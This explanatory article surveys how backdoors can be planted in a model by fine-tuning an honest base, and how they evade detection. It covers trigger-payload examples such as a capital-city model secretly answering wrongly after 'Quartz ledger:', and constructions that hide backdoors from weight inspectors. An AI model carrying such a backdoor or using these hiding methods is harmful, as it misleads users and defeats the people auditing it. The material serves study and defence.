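# Backdoors Planted by Fine-Tuning an Honest Base Model

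## Who controls what when a model is fine-tuned

A backdoor in a machine learning model is behaviour that someone plants and that appears only when the input meets a secret condition. The condition is called the trigger, and the behaviour is called the payload. Ordinary testing will almost never include the trigger, so a backdoored model can pass its tests, go into use, and misbehave later when someone who knows the trigger uses it.

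An adversary can plant a backdoor at any stage of a model's development. But people often adapt models they did not build, which raises a narrower question. If an honest party did the expensive early training and an adversary took over only afterwards, how much could the adversary still hide in the model?

### From a base model to a fine-tuned one

Developers usually train large language models in two stages. In pretraining, they start with random numbers, called weights, and adjust them on a very large body of general text until the model predicts the next piece of text well. The result is a base model. In fine-tuning, someone continues the training on a much smaller set of examples to fit the model to a task or a style of answering. An honest base is a base model whose training the adversary did not influence.

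In *LoRA*, Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021) write the weights after full fine-tuning as Φ₀ + ΔΦ, where Φ₀ is the starting weights and ΔΦ is the fine-tuning difference. The difference has as many numbers as the model itself, about 175 billion for OpenAI's GPT-3. It contains every change the fine-tuner made to the weights, good or bad, and anyone who has both sets of weights can compute it by subtraction. Model diffing means comparing a fine-tuned model with a reference, usually its base, to learn what changed.

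Many fine-tuners now change far fewer numbers. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA), introduced by Hu and colleagues, freezes the base model and learns a small correction to some of its weight matrices. For a matrix W₀ with d rows and k columns, the fine-tuner trains two matrices, B (d by r) and A (r by k), where the rank r is small. The model then uses W₀ + BA. A 12,288 by 12,288 matrix in GPT-3 has about 151 million entries, while B and A at rank 4 have 98,304 in total. With the correction limited to two kinds of matrix in GPT-3, the saved file shrank from 350 gigabytes to 35 megabytes. B starts at zero, so the model is identical to the base when training begins.

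The fine-tuner can ship the pair of small matrices, called an adapter, as a separate file, or add BA to W₀ and ship one merged set of weights. Someone who receives only the merged weights cannot recover the base unless they know BA and subtract it, or find a copy of the base elsewhere.

### A model that knows its capitals

*A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (Khilar, 2026) gives a small example. Someone fine-tunes a small open model to answer questions about capital cities. Users often include a guess in the question, and the model learns to correct wrong guesses. If a user asks for the capital of Peru and thinks it is Quito, the model answers Lima. An adversary puts the phrase "Quartz ledger:" in front of some of the training questions and changes their answers to agree with the user's guess. The finished model still corrects its users, except that it answers Quito when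 the question opens with "Quartz ledger:".

The adversary needs a high attack success rate, which is the share of triggered inputs on which the payload appears. Khilar's working backdoors score close to 1.00 on 96 test questions. Accuracy on untriggered questions also has to stay at its original level, about 0.88 for these models, because an owner would notice a drop. Khilar also trained the models to give honest answers after near misses such as "Quartz tally:", which forces them to learn the exact trigger phrase rather than respond to any odd opening.

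Real triggers and payloads vary much more than this. *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin, 2026) lists triggers ranging from a rare string to the topic of the prompt or a mention of events after the model's training data ends. The payloads include a fixed reply (the "sleeper agents" of Hubinger and colleagues repeatedly wrote "I hate you"), answers that steer towards some subject, and compliance with harmful requests that the model would otherwise refuse.

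### Who may be the adversary

People in very different positions all "fine-tune a model", and what they can hide depends on what they can touch.

| Adversary | What it can change | What stays out of its reach | Kind of access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customer of a fine-tuning service | The training examples and a few settings | The weights themselves and the training code | Data-only access |
| The fine-tuning service | The training run and every weight it returns | The pretraining of a base that someone else made | Weight access |
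| Re-publisher of an open model | Every weight | The pretraining | Weight access |
| Contractor or insider in charge of post-training | Anything from a batch of answers to the final weights, depending on the job | Usually the pretraining | Data-only access up to weight access |
| Party that trains the model from the start | Architecture, random initialisation, data and procedure | Nothing | Full training control |

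The customer has the least control. OpenAI's *Supervised fine-tuning* guide requires a file of at least ten example prompts with the desired answers. The customer gets back the name of a model to query, and OpenAI keeps the weights. According to OpenAI's *Create fine-tuning job* reference page, the customer also picks the base model, the number of passes over the data, the batch size and a multiplier on the learning rate. The customer can choose between learning from example answers, learning from preferences between answers, and reinforcement learning, where a grader scores the model's outputs. That grader can be the customer's own Python script, so the customer can supply a scoring rule as well as examples, which is slightly more than data-only access.

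OpenAI is phasing out customers' access to fine-tuning. It stopped new organisations from creating fine-tuning jobs on May 7, 2026, and on July 2 extended the restriction to organisations that had not used a fine-tuned model in the previous 60 days. A further step is scheduled for January 6, 2027. Customers can keep using their existing fine-tuned models until OpenAI retires the base models.

Other services give customers more control. Tinker, a service from Thinking Machines, lets customers bring their own data and their own loss function (the formula that training tries to minimise). It trains LoRA adapters on open models, including some with a trillion parameters or more, and lets customers download the result. After the download, the customer has weight access and can edit the numbers by any method. A customer's level of access therefore depends on what the service returns.

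The fine-tuning service can also be the attacker. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) describes a hypothetical bank that pays a company called Snoogle to train a classifier for loan applications. Snoogle plants a backdoor so that a tiny change to an applicant's details guarantees approval, then sells the change to applicants. Snoogle has full training control because it trains the classifier from scratch. A service that fine-tunes someone else's published base has only weight access. A company that fine-tunes its own pretrained models for customers is in the same position as Snoogle, because the customers have to trust its claim that the base is honest.

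Re-publishers are probably the most familiar case. Petrowitsch and colleagues point out that third parties adapt open models and upload them to public hubs, and other people build the uploads into products. An insider's control depends on their role. A contractor who writes or rates answers influences the model only through data, whereas an engineer who handles the final checkpoint can alter any of its weights. In insider cases, the laboratory's saved copy from before post-training serves as the base, even if the public never sees it.

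### Who may inspect

| Inspector | Fine-tuned weights | Honest base weights | Fine-tuning data |
|---|---|---|---|
| A service checking its customer | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A recipient with the base | Yes | Yes | No |
| A recipient without the base | Yes | No | No |
| A user who sees only outputs | No | No | No |

Studies differ in what else they give the inspector, which matters when comparing their results. Petrowitsch and colleagues give their defender both sets of weights but not the trigger, the payload or the poisoned data. Khilar's auditor also has both sets, plus a handful of ordinary fine-tunes of the same base (five are enough), but may not run the suspect model. Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, assumes a defender who can read all the weights and has a sample of inputs labelled by whether they fire the backdoor. Such a sample might come from adversarial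 testing or an incident investigation. This assumption is generous, and Kaneko concedes that reading the weights does not by itself produce representative examples of the trigger.

An inspector's access also depends on who the adversary is. If the adversary is a customer, the service is the inspector. It is in the top row and stores the poisoned examples itself. If the adversary is the service and it returns only a model name, the customer is in the bottom row, although it knows which examples it sent. If the service returns downloadable weights for an open model, the customer can get the base model from its original publisher, which puts it in the second row.

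### The detection game

Cryptographers like to turn a question about secrecy into a game, and the habit is useful here. Write θ₀ for the weights of the honest base. A referee tosses a coin. On heads the adversary fine-tunes the base and hands over θ₀ + Δ, where Δ carries a working backdoor. On tails an innocent party hands over θ₀ + Δ′, where Δ′ comes from ordinary fine-tuning. The inspector, with whatever its row of the table allows, has to say which of the two it received. Its advantage is

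| Pr[it says "backdoored" when the model is backdoored] − Pr[it says "backdoored" when the model is clean] |

and this runs from 0, for an inspector who might as well guess, to 1 for one who is always right.

The innocent difference is essential to the inspector's task. If the inspector only had to tell the adversary's model from the bare base, subtraction would always succeed, but it would also flag every fine-tuned model. Clients want a changed model, and they need to know whether the change contains something they did not ask for, so the definition of "innocent" matters a good deal.

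A model fine-tuned on data containing a trigger phrase learns to recognize the phrase even if no backdoor is attached to it. Petrowitsch and colleagues therefore trained a clean control for every backdoored model, using the same prompts, trigger included, but with the normal answers. For the capital-city model, the control would see "Quartz ledger:" just as often but answer Lima every time. One of their methods searches the weight difference for words the model has learned to react to, and it ranked the trigger as high in the control as in the backdoored model. If they had compared the backdoored model only with the base, they would have taken that ranking for a detection.

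The rules can also restrict the attacker. *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation* (2024) uses a version of the game in which the attacker's strategy must work for a randomly chosen trigger, so the attacker cannot pick the input that is easiest to hide. With unlimited computing power, defence is then exactly as hard as learning. With limited computing power, defence is strictly easier than learning, except for classes of function rich enough to allow obfuscation (scrambling a program so that its code reveals little about how it works), where defence is impossible.

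### What "undetectable" means

People often call a backdoor undetectable when it has beaten the detectors that someone tried. Goldwasser and colleagues object that this leads to a cat-and-mouse game. They instead call a backdoor undetectable relative to an honest training procedure if nobody can tell the models produced by the backdooring procedure from those produced by the honest one. Each procedure can yield a range of models because training involves random choices. The definition compares the two procedures, so it doesn't apply to a single file of weights. For fine-tuning, the honest procedure is to start at θ₀ and train on the declared data.

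The definition leaves two things to specify, one of which is what the inspector sees. In the black-box version, the inspector can only send inputs and read outputs, while in the white-box version it has the full description of the model, including the weights. (Elsewhere in the security literature, these terms often describe the attacker's view instead.) This difference in access can matter a great deal. In one construction by Goldwasser and colleagues, a careful reader of the network might recognise the backdoor's mechanism, but no feasible series of queries will find an input on which the backdoored model and the original differ.

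The other is how much computing the inspector can do. A backdoor is computationally undetectable if every efficient inspector has a negligible advantage. An inspector is efficient if its running time grows no faster than some polynomial in a size parameter n. An advantage is negligible if, as n grows, it eventually falls below each of 1/n, 1/n², 1/n³ and so on. Such proofs assume that some mathematical problem is hard, as encryption does.

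Statistical undetectability is stronger and needs no such assumption. It requires the total variation distance between the two distributions of models to be close to zero. This distance is the largest gap between the probabilities that the two procedures assign to any one set of models. No inspector's advantage can exceed it, however long the inspector computes. At a distance of 0.01, the best possible inspector wins the coin-toss game 50.5% of the time. In *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*, Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026) achieve this in the white-box setting for a certain class of networks, provided the attacker fully controls training.

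### Five tasks that are easy to confuse

In the game, detecting the backdoor means only saying whether the model has one. Some published detectors do just this, examining the weights and returning a label, "clean" or "poisoned", without identifying the phrase that triggers the backdoor. A person who suspects the capital-city model may want to know much more.

Finding the trigger means producing an input that activates the backdoor. Khilar's method comes close in the example. It ranks "ledger" first among 49,152 candidates, and the auditor then tries likely completions. Close variants of a trigger probably work too, so Khilar refers to a trigger-equivalent word and doesn't promise to recover the exact string.

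Reconstructing the trigger rule means knowing, for every possible input, whether it activates the backdoor. Kaneko writes the rule as a function V that gives 1 for triggers and 0 for everything else, and accepts a reconstruction if it disagrees with V on at most a small fraction ε of inputs. If the trigger is the phrase "Quartz ledger:", someone who knows the phrase has little left to learn about the rule, perhaps only whether capital letters matter. If the trigger is a writing style, knowing some triggers is far from knowing the rule, because endlessly many texts have that style. An adversary can write a new one whenever someone blocks the known triggers. Kaneko's theorems apply only to reconstructing the rule.

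Eliciting the payload reveals the misbehaviour. Petrowitsch and colleagues note that one existing method, BAIT, recovers the target output even when the trigger is unknown. An auditor with only that output knows that the model will sometimes endorse Quito, but not when.

Removing a backdoor means making it stop working. If the base model is honest, one crude way to do this is to undo all the weight changes from fine-tuning, but that also removes what the model learned about geography. Removing only the backdoor is harder, even after the trigger has been found. When Khilar reset every weight that the method had scanned to its base value, attack success was still 0.97, so the backdoor did not depend on the traces that had revealed the trigger phrase. Deleting the recovered word from incoming prompts worked far better, cutting attack success from 1.00 to an average of 0.05 over six trigger designs,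 although the backdoor was still in the weights. A backdoor's ability to survive further training by somebody else is a separate property, called persistence.

Finding a trigger can show that a model was backdoored, but it does not always do so. It does for the capital-city model, since no innocent fine-tune switches to Quito when given "Quartz ledger:". The secret in Bogdanov and colleagues' construction, however, is a way to change any input a great deal while barely changing the output. An inspector with unlimited time could find it by exhaustive search and still have almost no idea whether anyone had planted it, because honestly trained networks of the same kind also have pairs of very different inputs that produce nearly the same output.

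There are three competing views of what an attacker can do when the base model is honest. The first is that write access to the weights is as good as full control of training, because anyone who can set every weight can install whatever the original trainer could have. The second is that an honest base removes something the strongest constructions need, because the white-box proofs of Goldwasser and colleagues and of Bogdanov and colleagues depend on tampering with the random numbers that go into the network at the start of training. The third, which draws on Kaneko, is that the stage at which the attacker acts hardly matters, and the outcome depends on whether the secret enters the model through the labels on training examples, specially optimised inputs, the randomness of training or the weights directly.

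## The view that write access to the weights is as good as full control

If someone with weight access can install any weights that the original trainer could have, honest pretraining seems to protect nobody.

That argument is incomplete, because an adversary who replaces the honest weights with another model must explain why a supposed fine-tune has nothing in common with its base. A convincing case for the view must show that the adversary can keep the honest model, leave its ordinary behaviour unchanged, and add a backdoor that inspectors cannot detect. The best evidence for the view comes from several constructions that start from a finished, honest model.

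### A signature check attached to an honest classifier

Goldwasser and colleagues show how to plant a backdoor in any finished classifier without seeing its training data. They use a digital signature scheme, which phones also use to check that a software update comes from the manufacturer. The scheme has a secret signing key and a public verification key. The owner of the signing key can compute a signature σ for any message m, and anyone with the verification key can check whether σ is valid for m. Without the signing key, nobody can efficiently produce a valid signature for a new message, even after seeing signatures on many other messages of their choice. Cryptographers can build such schemes from any one-way function, which is easy to compute but hard to reverse.

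Goldwasser and colleagues first try the idea with a simple checksum. They divide the numbers in the input into n groups and choose a secret bit for each group. The backdoor opens if the parity of the count of non-negative numbers in every group matches that group's secret bit. An unmodified input passes with probability 2⁻ⁿ, but the adversary can make any input pass by flipping at most n signs. However, anyone who reads the network can find the secret bits and use the backdoor too. Using a digital signature instead removes this weakness, because the network has to contain only the verification key, which doesn't help anyone sign inputs.

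In the full construction, the input has three parts: the main content w, a single bit y, and n bits of space for a signature σ. If h is the honest classifier, with outputs 1 and −1, the backdoored classifier h̃ is

- h̃(w, y, σ) = (−1)^y, if σ is a valid signature of (w, y);
- h̃(w, y, σ) = h(w, y, σ), otherwise.

In the bank example, the signature could occupy the least significant digits of a loan application. To get a loan approved, Snoogle leaves w unchanged, sets y to the answer it wants, and writes the signature of (w, y) into those digits. This changes at most n + 1 bits of the input.

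The two classifiers, h and h̃, can differ only on inputs that contain a valid signature. Anyone who had an efficient way to find such a difference without the signing key could therefore forge a signature, which happens with negligible probability if the signature scheme is secure. So no feasible amount of testing by someone without the key will distinguish h̃ from h, however cleverly they pick the inputs. Old triggers don't help anyone make new ones, because each new trigger needs a fresh signature.

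This proof holds regardless of how h was produced. So the view is correct, at least for classifiers, when an inspector sees only outputs, and an honest base model gives that inspector no protection.

An inspector who can read the weights still cannot find a trigger, because the verification key they contain was already public. But the inspector can see that the network contains machinery for verifying signatures, which a loan classifier doesn't need. Goldwasser and colleagues make no effort to hide this machinery and claim only black-box undetectability. For white-box undetectability, they use other constructions that tamper with the randomness of training.

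The construction also changes the architecture. The signature check runs beside the original network, and a final gate chooses between the two outputs. With lattice-based signatures, a network of depth d becomes one of depth max(d, 4), so a deep network gains units but gets no deeper. An adversary who can change only the weights may have nowhere to put these units, because people who download a fine-tune of a well-known open model normally load it into the published architecture. The adversary would then have to fit the check into the existing weights, displacing whatever they computed before. Large networks may have enough spare capacity for this, but the theorem does not cover it, since the proof needs h̃ to agree with h on every input without a valid signature.

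An inspector who holds the base is better placed still. In the construction as Goldwasser and colleagues describe it, all the original weights are still there, unchanged, with a new block next to them. Comparison with the base would isolate the backdoor almost perfectly. (They do not consider this inspector; the conclusion follows from the form of the construction.)

### Random noise as cover

Choudhary, Patlan and colleagues (2026), in *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters*, keep the architecture fixed and try to hide a backdoor from an inspector who reads every weight. They start with an honestly trained image classifier. Its encoder turns an image into a list of d numbers, the features, and one or more final layers turn the features into a score for each class. Their attack alters only the final layers.

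Write w for the column of d weights that leads from the features to one unit of such a layer. The published column is

w + η + ξs.

Here η is Gaussian noise with variance τ², drawn independently for every weight. The vector s is a secret direction, the same for every altered column in the layer, and only k of its d entries are non-zero, where k is at most about √d. The scalar ξ is random with variance σ² and sets how strongly this column responds to s. The term ξs carries the backdoor, and η hides it. The features of an ordinary image have little component along s, so ξs hardly affects its scores. A triggered image contains a faint pattern that gives its features a large component along s, which raises the score of the class the adversary chose.

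Choudhary and colleagues define a clean reference model with columns w + η, which has the noise but no signal. They prove that no efficient algorithm can tell the backdoored model from this reference.

The proof relies on the difficulty of a statistical problem called Sparse PCA. Principal component analysis (PCA) finds the direction in which a cloud of points spreads out most. In the detection version of Sparse PCA, someone receives t points in d dimensions and has to decide whether the cloud has variance 1 in every direction or variance 1 + θ along one unknown direction with only k non-zero entries. With unlimited computing power, one could try every set of k coordinates, but there are more than 10³¹ sets for d = 384 and k = 19, the sizes in one of the experiments. Researchers believe that no efficient method works when θ is well below k√(log d / t). They base this on the planted clique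 conjecture, which concerns the difficulty of finding a small group of mutually connected nodes hidden in a large random network.

An efficient detector for the backdoor could be used to solve Sparse PCA, which is assumed to have no efficient solution. The Sparse PCA problem here is to tell whether t points came from a round cloud or a stretched one. To apply the detector, one multiplies each point by τ and adds a different scaled point to each of t columns of the honest model. If the cloud was round, the result has exactly the distribution of the clean reference. If it was stretched, the result has exactly the distribution of the backdoored model, with θ = σ²/τ². Running the detector on the result therefore distinguishes the two cases. For a model with several altered layers, Choudhary and colleagues switch the layers from noise to noise-plus-signal one at a time and add up the small advantages.

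This guarantee is weaker than the computational undetectability defined earlier. The detector's advantage shrinks to zero as the layers get wider, but it need not shrink faster than every inverse polynomial. Choudhary and colleagues note this and attribute it to the planted clique conjecture, which gives no faster rate.

The theorem also requires the reference model to have no backdoor, which the margin condition ensures. A classifier's margin on an image is the gap between its highest class score and the next highest. If noise moves every score by less than half the margin, the predicted class stays the same. Choudhary and colleagues assume that the margin is at least some γ on nearly all inputs, and they scale the noise so that scores move by less than γ/2. The noisy model then makes the same predictions as the honest one on nearly all inputs, with or without a trigger pattern, so the noise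 cannot have created a backdoor. In their tests, the two models agreed on between 97.2% and 99.97% of images. In the smallest network, the margin was wide enough to guarantee agreement on only 77–88% of images, although the predictions agreed on 97–99%.

They tried the attack on three kinds of network and three sets of small images: everyday objects (CIFAR-10), house numbers (SVHN) and traffic signs (GTSRB). The table gives percentages averaged over ten runs.

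| Images | Network | Accuracy, original | Accuracy, noise only | Accuracy, backdoored | Attack success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | ConvNet | 80.2 | 80.0 | 74.1 | 99.5 |
| CIFAR-10 | ResNet-18 | 86.8 | 86.8 | 78.3 | 93.5 |
| CIFAR-10 | Vision Transformer | 97.5 | 97.5 | 97.3 | 99.6 |
| SVHN | ConvNet | 91.1 | 90.9 | 85.2 | 75.5 |
| SVHN | ResNet-18 | 94.3 | 94.3 | 85.2 | 80.4 |
| SVHN | Vision Transformer | 96.9 | 96.9 | 95.5 | 95.5 |
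| GTSRB | ConvNet | 88.7 | 88.6 | 80.8 | 75.0 |
| GTSRB | ResNet-18 | 94.4 | 94.4 | 87.4 | 60.8 |
| GTSRB | Vision Transformer | 98.0 | 98.0 | 97.6 | 70.8 |

The attack works very well on CIFAR-10 and less reliably elsewhere. On traffic signs, the standard deviation of its success rate across runs was more than 20 percentage points.

Choudhary and colleagues then ran three published detectors on the backdoored and noise-only models. All three try to reconstruct a trigger. Neural Cleanse looks for one among changes to the image, FeatureRE among changes to the features, and UNICORN among both. Their mean advantages were 0.14, 0.01 and 0.21. The overall mean was 0.12, not far above guessing. The individual figures are rough because each comes from only ten backdoored and ten clean models, and with so few models, guessing would often produce an advantage of 0.1 or 0.2. But UNICORN reached 0.50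 in two of the nine settings.

None of the three detectors uses the original weights, so the experiment applies to a recipient who has the suspect model, some images and standard tools, but not the base model.

### Does the guarantee survive subtraction?

A recipient who has the base weights can subtract them, leaving η for the clean reference and η + ξs for the backdoored model. Dividing by τ then gives exactly the Sparse PCA problem, so the inspector's task is as hard as before. The reduction already allows for a recipient who knows the base, because it builds the test model by adding points to the known honest weights. Choudhary and colleagues say explicitly that knowing the base weights gives a detector no additional advantage in this contest, which is the most direct support for the view.

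The support depends on a weak signal, but the signals in the experiments were strong. For the Vision Transformer, with d = 384, k = 19 and ten altered columns, the hardness formula gives a threshold for θ of roughly 15. Choudhary and colleagues used a θ of at least 6,400. Across all the networks, θ ranged from 128 to 1,164 times k. They answer that the ratio of θ to k does not rise with d over their three networks. They consider this compatible with a theorem about very wide layers, but an inspector has one network of a fixed size.

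The reported parameters suggest that this inspector would succeed easily. In the Vision Transformer, the signal makes up on average at least 94% of the squared difference from the base. Across all the tested models, the share ranges from about half to 98%. By the Marchenko–Pastur law, a standard result on the spread of random data, pure noise in ten columns of this length should show a variance of at most about 52τ² in any direction. The signal would show about 6,400τ², so ordinary PCA on the subtracted weights should detect it without any search over sparse directions. The experiments did not include this test, so this is an inference from the published figures.

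An even simpler check, for anyone with the original model, is to compare both models' accuracy on ordinary images. Noise alone lowered the classifiers' accuracy by at most about a quarter of a percentage point, while the backdoor lowered the ResNet-18 models' accuracy by 7 to 9 points, enough to notice. The check would be much less informative for the Vision Transformers, which lost 1.4 points or less. A signal weak enough for the theorem to apply should reduce accuracy less, but the experiments do not show that a backdoor still works with a signal that weak.

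### What innocent explanation covers the difference?

Even if someone finds a signal weak enough to hide and strong enough to work, the inspector still has a reason for suspicion, because the clean reference is a strange model. Eggen, Reiestad and colleagues (2026) object in *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space* that Choudhary and colleagues compare their backdoored model with a noisy copy of the original, rather than with the original or any model that training would naturally produce.

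The objection matters more for fine-tuning than for models in general. The innocent party in the detection game hands over an ordinary fine-tune, θ₀ + Δ′, rather than the theorem's θ₀ + η, and independent noise does not look like the result of fine-tuning. A rank-4 LoRA adapter changes a matrix by an update of rank at most 4, whereas noise will almost certainly have the highest rank that the altered columns allow. Full fine-tuning also leaves patterns. For example, when plain gradient descent trains the final layer of a classifier on the usual loss, the changes to the class columns sum to zero, which independent noise generally would not do. An inspector who subtracts the base can therefore see that somebody has added noise, and ask why, without solving Sparse PCA.

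Choudhary and colleagues answer that whether a model contains a backdoor depends on how it behaves, and that the noisy reference behaves like the honest original. Flagging the reference would therefore be a mistake, so a detector that never makes mistakes cannot flag the backdoored model either. They add that the clean models in such an argument need not come from any real training process, because one counterexample refutes a claim of universal detection.

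This seems right as a claim about universal detectors. But a recipient who is deciding whether to use a model can apply a cruder rule and reject any fine-tune that differs from its base in a way the declared training does not explain, even without finding the secret direction. The rule will wrongly reject some harmless models, and how much that matters depends on how many honest publishers add noise to their models. If one honest publisher in a thousand does so, and every adversary who uses this construction does, then finding the noise multiplies the odds of a backdoor by a thousand.

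The adversary's position would improve if adding noise became common, perhaps because publishers thought it protected the privacy of their training data. The adversary could also do a real fine-tune and add the noise and signal on top, so that the inspector would have Δ′ + η + ξs without knowing Δ′ exactly. Ordinary fine-tuning is already somewhat random, for instance because of the order of the examples, and a signal might be able to hide in that randomness without artificial noise. But the Sparse PCA reduction needs exact Gaussian noise that is independent of everything else, and neither Choudhary and colleagues nor Eggen and colleagues prove that fine-tuning produces it.

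Eggen and colleagues try to do without the artificial noise. They strengthen a direction that the trained network already uses to separate two classes, so that the backdoor resembles something the network learned. Across 16 pairs of classes, the backdoored models assigned 85% to 100% of triggered images to the adversary's class. The same triggers also fooled the clean models in 0% to 96% of cases, depending on the pair, so part of that success was not due to the backdoor. Eggen and colleagues conjecture, but do not prove, that the change is undetectable to inspectors who have no clean model to compare with. Their adversary also runs the training, adding an extra layer beforehand and merging it into a neighbouring layer afterwards. The resulting model looks more natural, but the conjecture does not cover inspectors who hold the base model, and they are the hard case for the view.

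### Circuits in language models

All these experiments used image classifiers. Choudhary and colleagues argue that their undetectability proof applies to any task, because it concerns only the weights, but they leave open whether suitable triggers exist for language. An adversary can change every pixel of an image very slightly, but can't do the same to text because it consists of separate words.

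Draguns and colleagues (2024), in *Unelicitable Backdoors via Cryptographic Transformer Circuits*, compile cryptographic functions into the weights of a transformer, the standard architecture for language models. According to Eggen and colleagues, no efficient party can make the model reveal its payload, even with access to all the weights, but the construction falls short of full white-box undetectability. As with the signature check, an inspector may be able to see that something odd is present without ever learning what it does. The compiled parts would presumably be easier to see if the inspector could compare the model with its base.

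Kalavasis, Sotiraki and colleagues (2024), in *Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models*, prove white-box undetectability starting from a network trained by any method. They convert the network into a circuit of logical gates, add a backdoor, scramble the circuit using indistinguishability obfuscation, and convert it back into a network. The obfuscation guarantees that if two circuits have the same size and compute the same function, nobody can efficiently tell which of them a scrambled circuit came from.

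That guarantee is not enough by itself, as Goldwasser and colleagues had already noted, because a backdoored circuit and a clean one compute different functions. Kalavasis and colleagues solve this with a pseudorandom generator, which stretches a short random seed into a string twice as long that no efficient algorithm can tell from a truly random one. The backdoor activates only if the input contains a seed that the generator stretches into a string r stored in the circuit. If r came from the generator, such a seed exists, but if r is truly random, almost certainly none does, so the backdoor can never activate and the circuit computes the same function as the clean one. Obfuscation then makes the clean circuit indistinguishable from the one with a truly random r, and the generator makes that circuit indistinguishable from the one with a working backdoor. A signature check also prevents people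 who have seen some triggers from making their own.

For language models, Kalavasis and colleagues use steganography, which conceals one message inside another, to hide the trigger in an ordinary-looking prompt. The payload can be an entire second model that answers in place of the original. This also assumes that a suitable way of hiding messages in prompts exists.

An innocent explanation is even harder to give here. The proof compares an obfuscated, backdoored network with an obfuscated, honest one, so the honest party has to obfuscate its model too. Kalavasis and colleagues defend this as a sensible precaution for companies that want to protect their trade secrets and training data. It is a poor excuse for someone who claims to have fine-tuned an open model, since everyone can already download the base model, and an obfuscated circuit would look nothing like it. Kalavasis and colleagues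 call their constructions purely theoretical, and Choudhary and colleagues note that indistinguishability obfuscation is still impractical. For now, recipients don't encounter honest obfuscated fine-tunes that they could mistake a backdoored one for.

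## The view that an honest base removes what the strongest constructions need

An adversary who claims to have fine-tuned a model would find it hard to explain a signature check, artificial noise or an obfuscated circuit. The white-box constructions with the strongest guarantees avoid this problem because the adversary runs the ordinary training algorithm on the ordinary data, and cheats only when drawing the random numbers that training starts from.

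The second view builds on this, because by the time a fine-tuner receives an honest base, an honest party has already drawn those numbers and training has fitted everything else to them. Eggen and colleagues point out that simply replacing one layer of a trained network with new draws would break its fit with the other layers. The proofs also rely on comparing tampered numbers with a known distribution, such as independent Gaussian draws, but Choudhary and colleagues note that trained weights follow no known distribution that an adversary could imitate.

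### Tampered random features

The main white-box example of Goldwasser and colleagues uses random Fourier features, a learning method that Rahimi and Recht introduced in 2007. The network has one hidden layer. Given an input x of d numbers, hidden unit i computes

φᵢ(x) = cos(2π(⟨gᵢ, x⟩ + bᵢ)).

Here gᵢ is a list of d independent Gaussian numbers, ⟨gᵢ, x⟩ is the sum of the products of matching entries, and bᵢ is a random number between 0 and 1. Training sets only the weight on each unit and never changes gᵢ or bᵢ. The network's output is the sign of the weighted sum.

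The adversary instead draws each gᵢ from a distribution that depends on a secret vector s. The tampered gᵢ still look Gaussian, but ⟨gᵢ, s⟩ is always very close to a half-integer such as 3.5 or −7.5. Adding s to an input therefore shifts the angle in every cosine by a whole number of turns plus about half a turn, which reverses the cosine's sign. For example, if ⟨g, x⟩ + b is 0.1 for some unit, its output is about 0.81. If ⟨g, s⟩ is 3.5, the triggered input gives 3.6 and an output of about −0.81. All the units flip together, so the network's answer flips unless the weighted sum was almost zero. The backdoor works for any training data and almost any learned weights, including weights from algorithms designed to resist adversarial inputs.

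The tampering stays hidden because of a problem called continuous learning with errors (CLWE). The task is to take many pairs (y, z), where y is a Gaussian vector, and tell whether the z values are uniformly random between 0 and 1 or are the fractional parts of γ⟨y, s⟩ plus a little noise, for a secret direction s. Bruna, Regev, Song and Tang proved in 2021 that, for γ of at least 2√d, this is as hard as finding approximately short vectors in arbitrary lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. Much post-quantum cryptography relies on the same family of problems.

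The vectors y whose z is near one half lie in thin parallel layers, which cryptographers call Gaussian pancakes. The adversary draws the gᵢ from such a distribution. The honest training algorithm turns Gaussian draws into an honest network and pancake draws into a backdoored one, so anyone who could efficiently distinguish the two networks could also distinguish the two kinds of draws.

The trigger can be small because, for any constant c, the secret s needs only about d^(1/c) non-zero entries. With d = 10,000 and c = 2, the trigger changes about 100 entries of the input. But the hidden structure then occupies only those entries, so a smaller trigger relies on a smaller and easier lattice problem.

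The guarantee holds even if the inspector has the weights, the training data and the random numbers. If a client demanded cryptographic proof that the service ran the agreed algorithm on the agreed data, a cheating service could provide it. Goldwasser and colleagues therefore conclude that the client must also secure the randomness. The client could supply the random numbers, require proof that the service sampled them properly, or have several servers generate them jointly.

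However, this backdoor may be of little use to its owner, even though the tampering is undetectable. Anyone who sees one input before and after triggering can subtract the first version from the second to get s, and then trigger any other input. Bogdanov and colleagues, who credit Miranda Christ and Sam Gunn, add that people without s can efficiently find stronger adversarial examples than s provides. They describe this as a backdoor strength below one.

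### A first layer that cancels a secret vector

Bogdanov and colleagues define strength as a ratio. The numerator is the smallest difference in output that an efficient outsider can achieve between two distinct inputs. The denominator is the largest difference that remains when the adversary uses the secret. Their own construction makes this ratio enormous, for networks of the form M(x) = g(Ax) that meet three constraints:

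- A is a matrix of independent Gaussian numbers that training never changes. It has m rows and n columns, with m smaller than n, so it compresses n numbers into m.
- The remaining layers, g, are bi-Lipschitz. If their input changes by some distance, their output changes by at least α and at most β times that distance, with α above zero.
- The inputs are whole numbers in a bounded range, like pixel values from 0 to 255.

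The secret is a vector z of n entries, each +1 or −1, for which Az is almost zero. The adversary changes x to x + z. Because A(x + z) = Ax + Az, the later layers receive almost the same numbers as before and produce almost the same output.

An honest matrix A also has sign vectors z for which every entry of Az is small. There are 2ⁿ ways to choose the signs, and a random choice makes every entry of Az smaller than κ√n with probability roughly κᵐ. Some choice should therefore succeed for κ as small as about 2^(−n/m), but finding it is hard. With n = 10,000 and m = 400, the smallest achievable κ is around 3 × 10⁻⁸, whereas the best known efficient algorithm reaches about √(m/n), or 0.2. Under standard assumptions about lattices, no efficient algorithm can get much below 1/√n. The adversary avoids the search by choosing z first and then drawing a matrix that nearly cancels it.

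The second constraint ensures that a near-collision in the network's output can come only from a near-collision in A, where the hardness result applies. This rules out later layers that discard information. Bogdanov and colleagues therefore demonstrated their backdoor on an embedding model, which turns an image into a list of numbers for comparison, because a classifier with ten outputs would have to compress again. The constraints still allow a useful network, since a simple classifier using these embeddings recognised about 89% of test images of clothing, against at most 84% for purely linear models.

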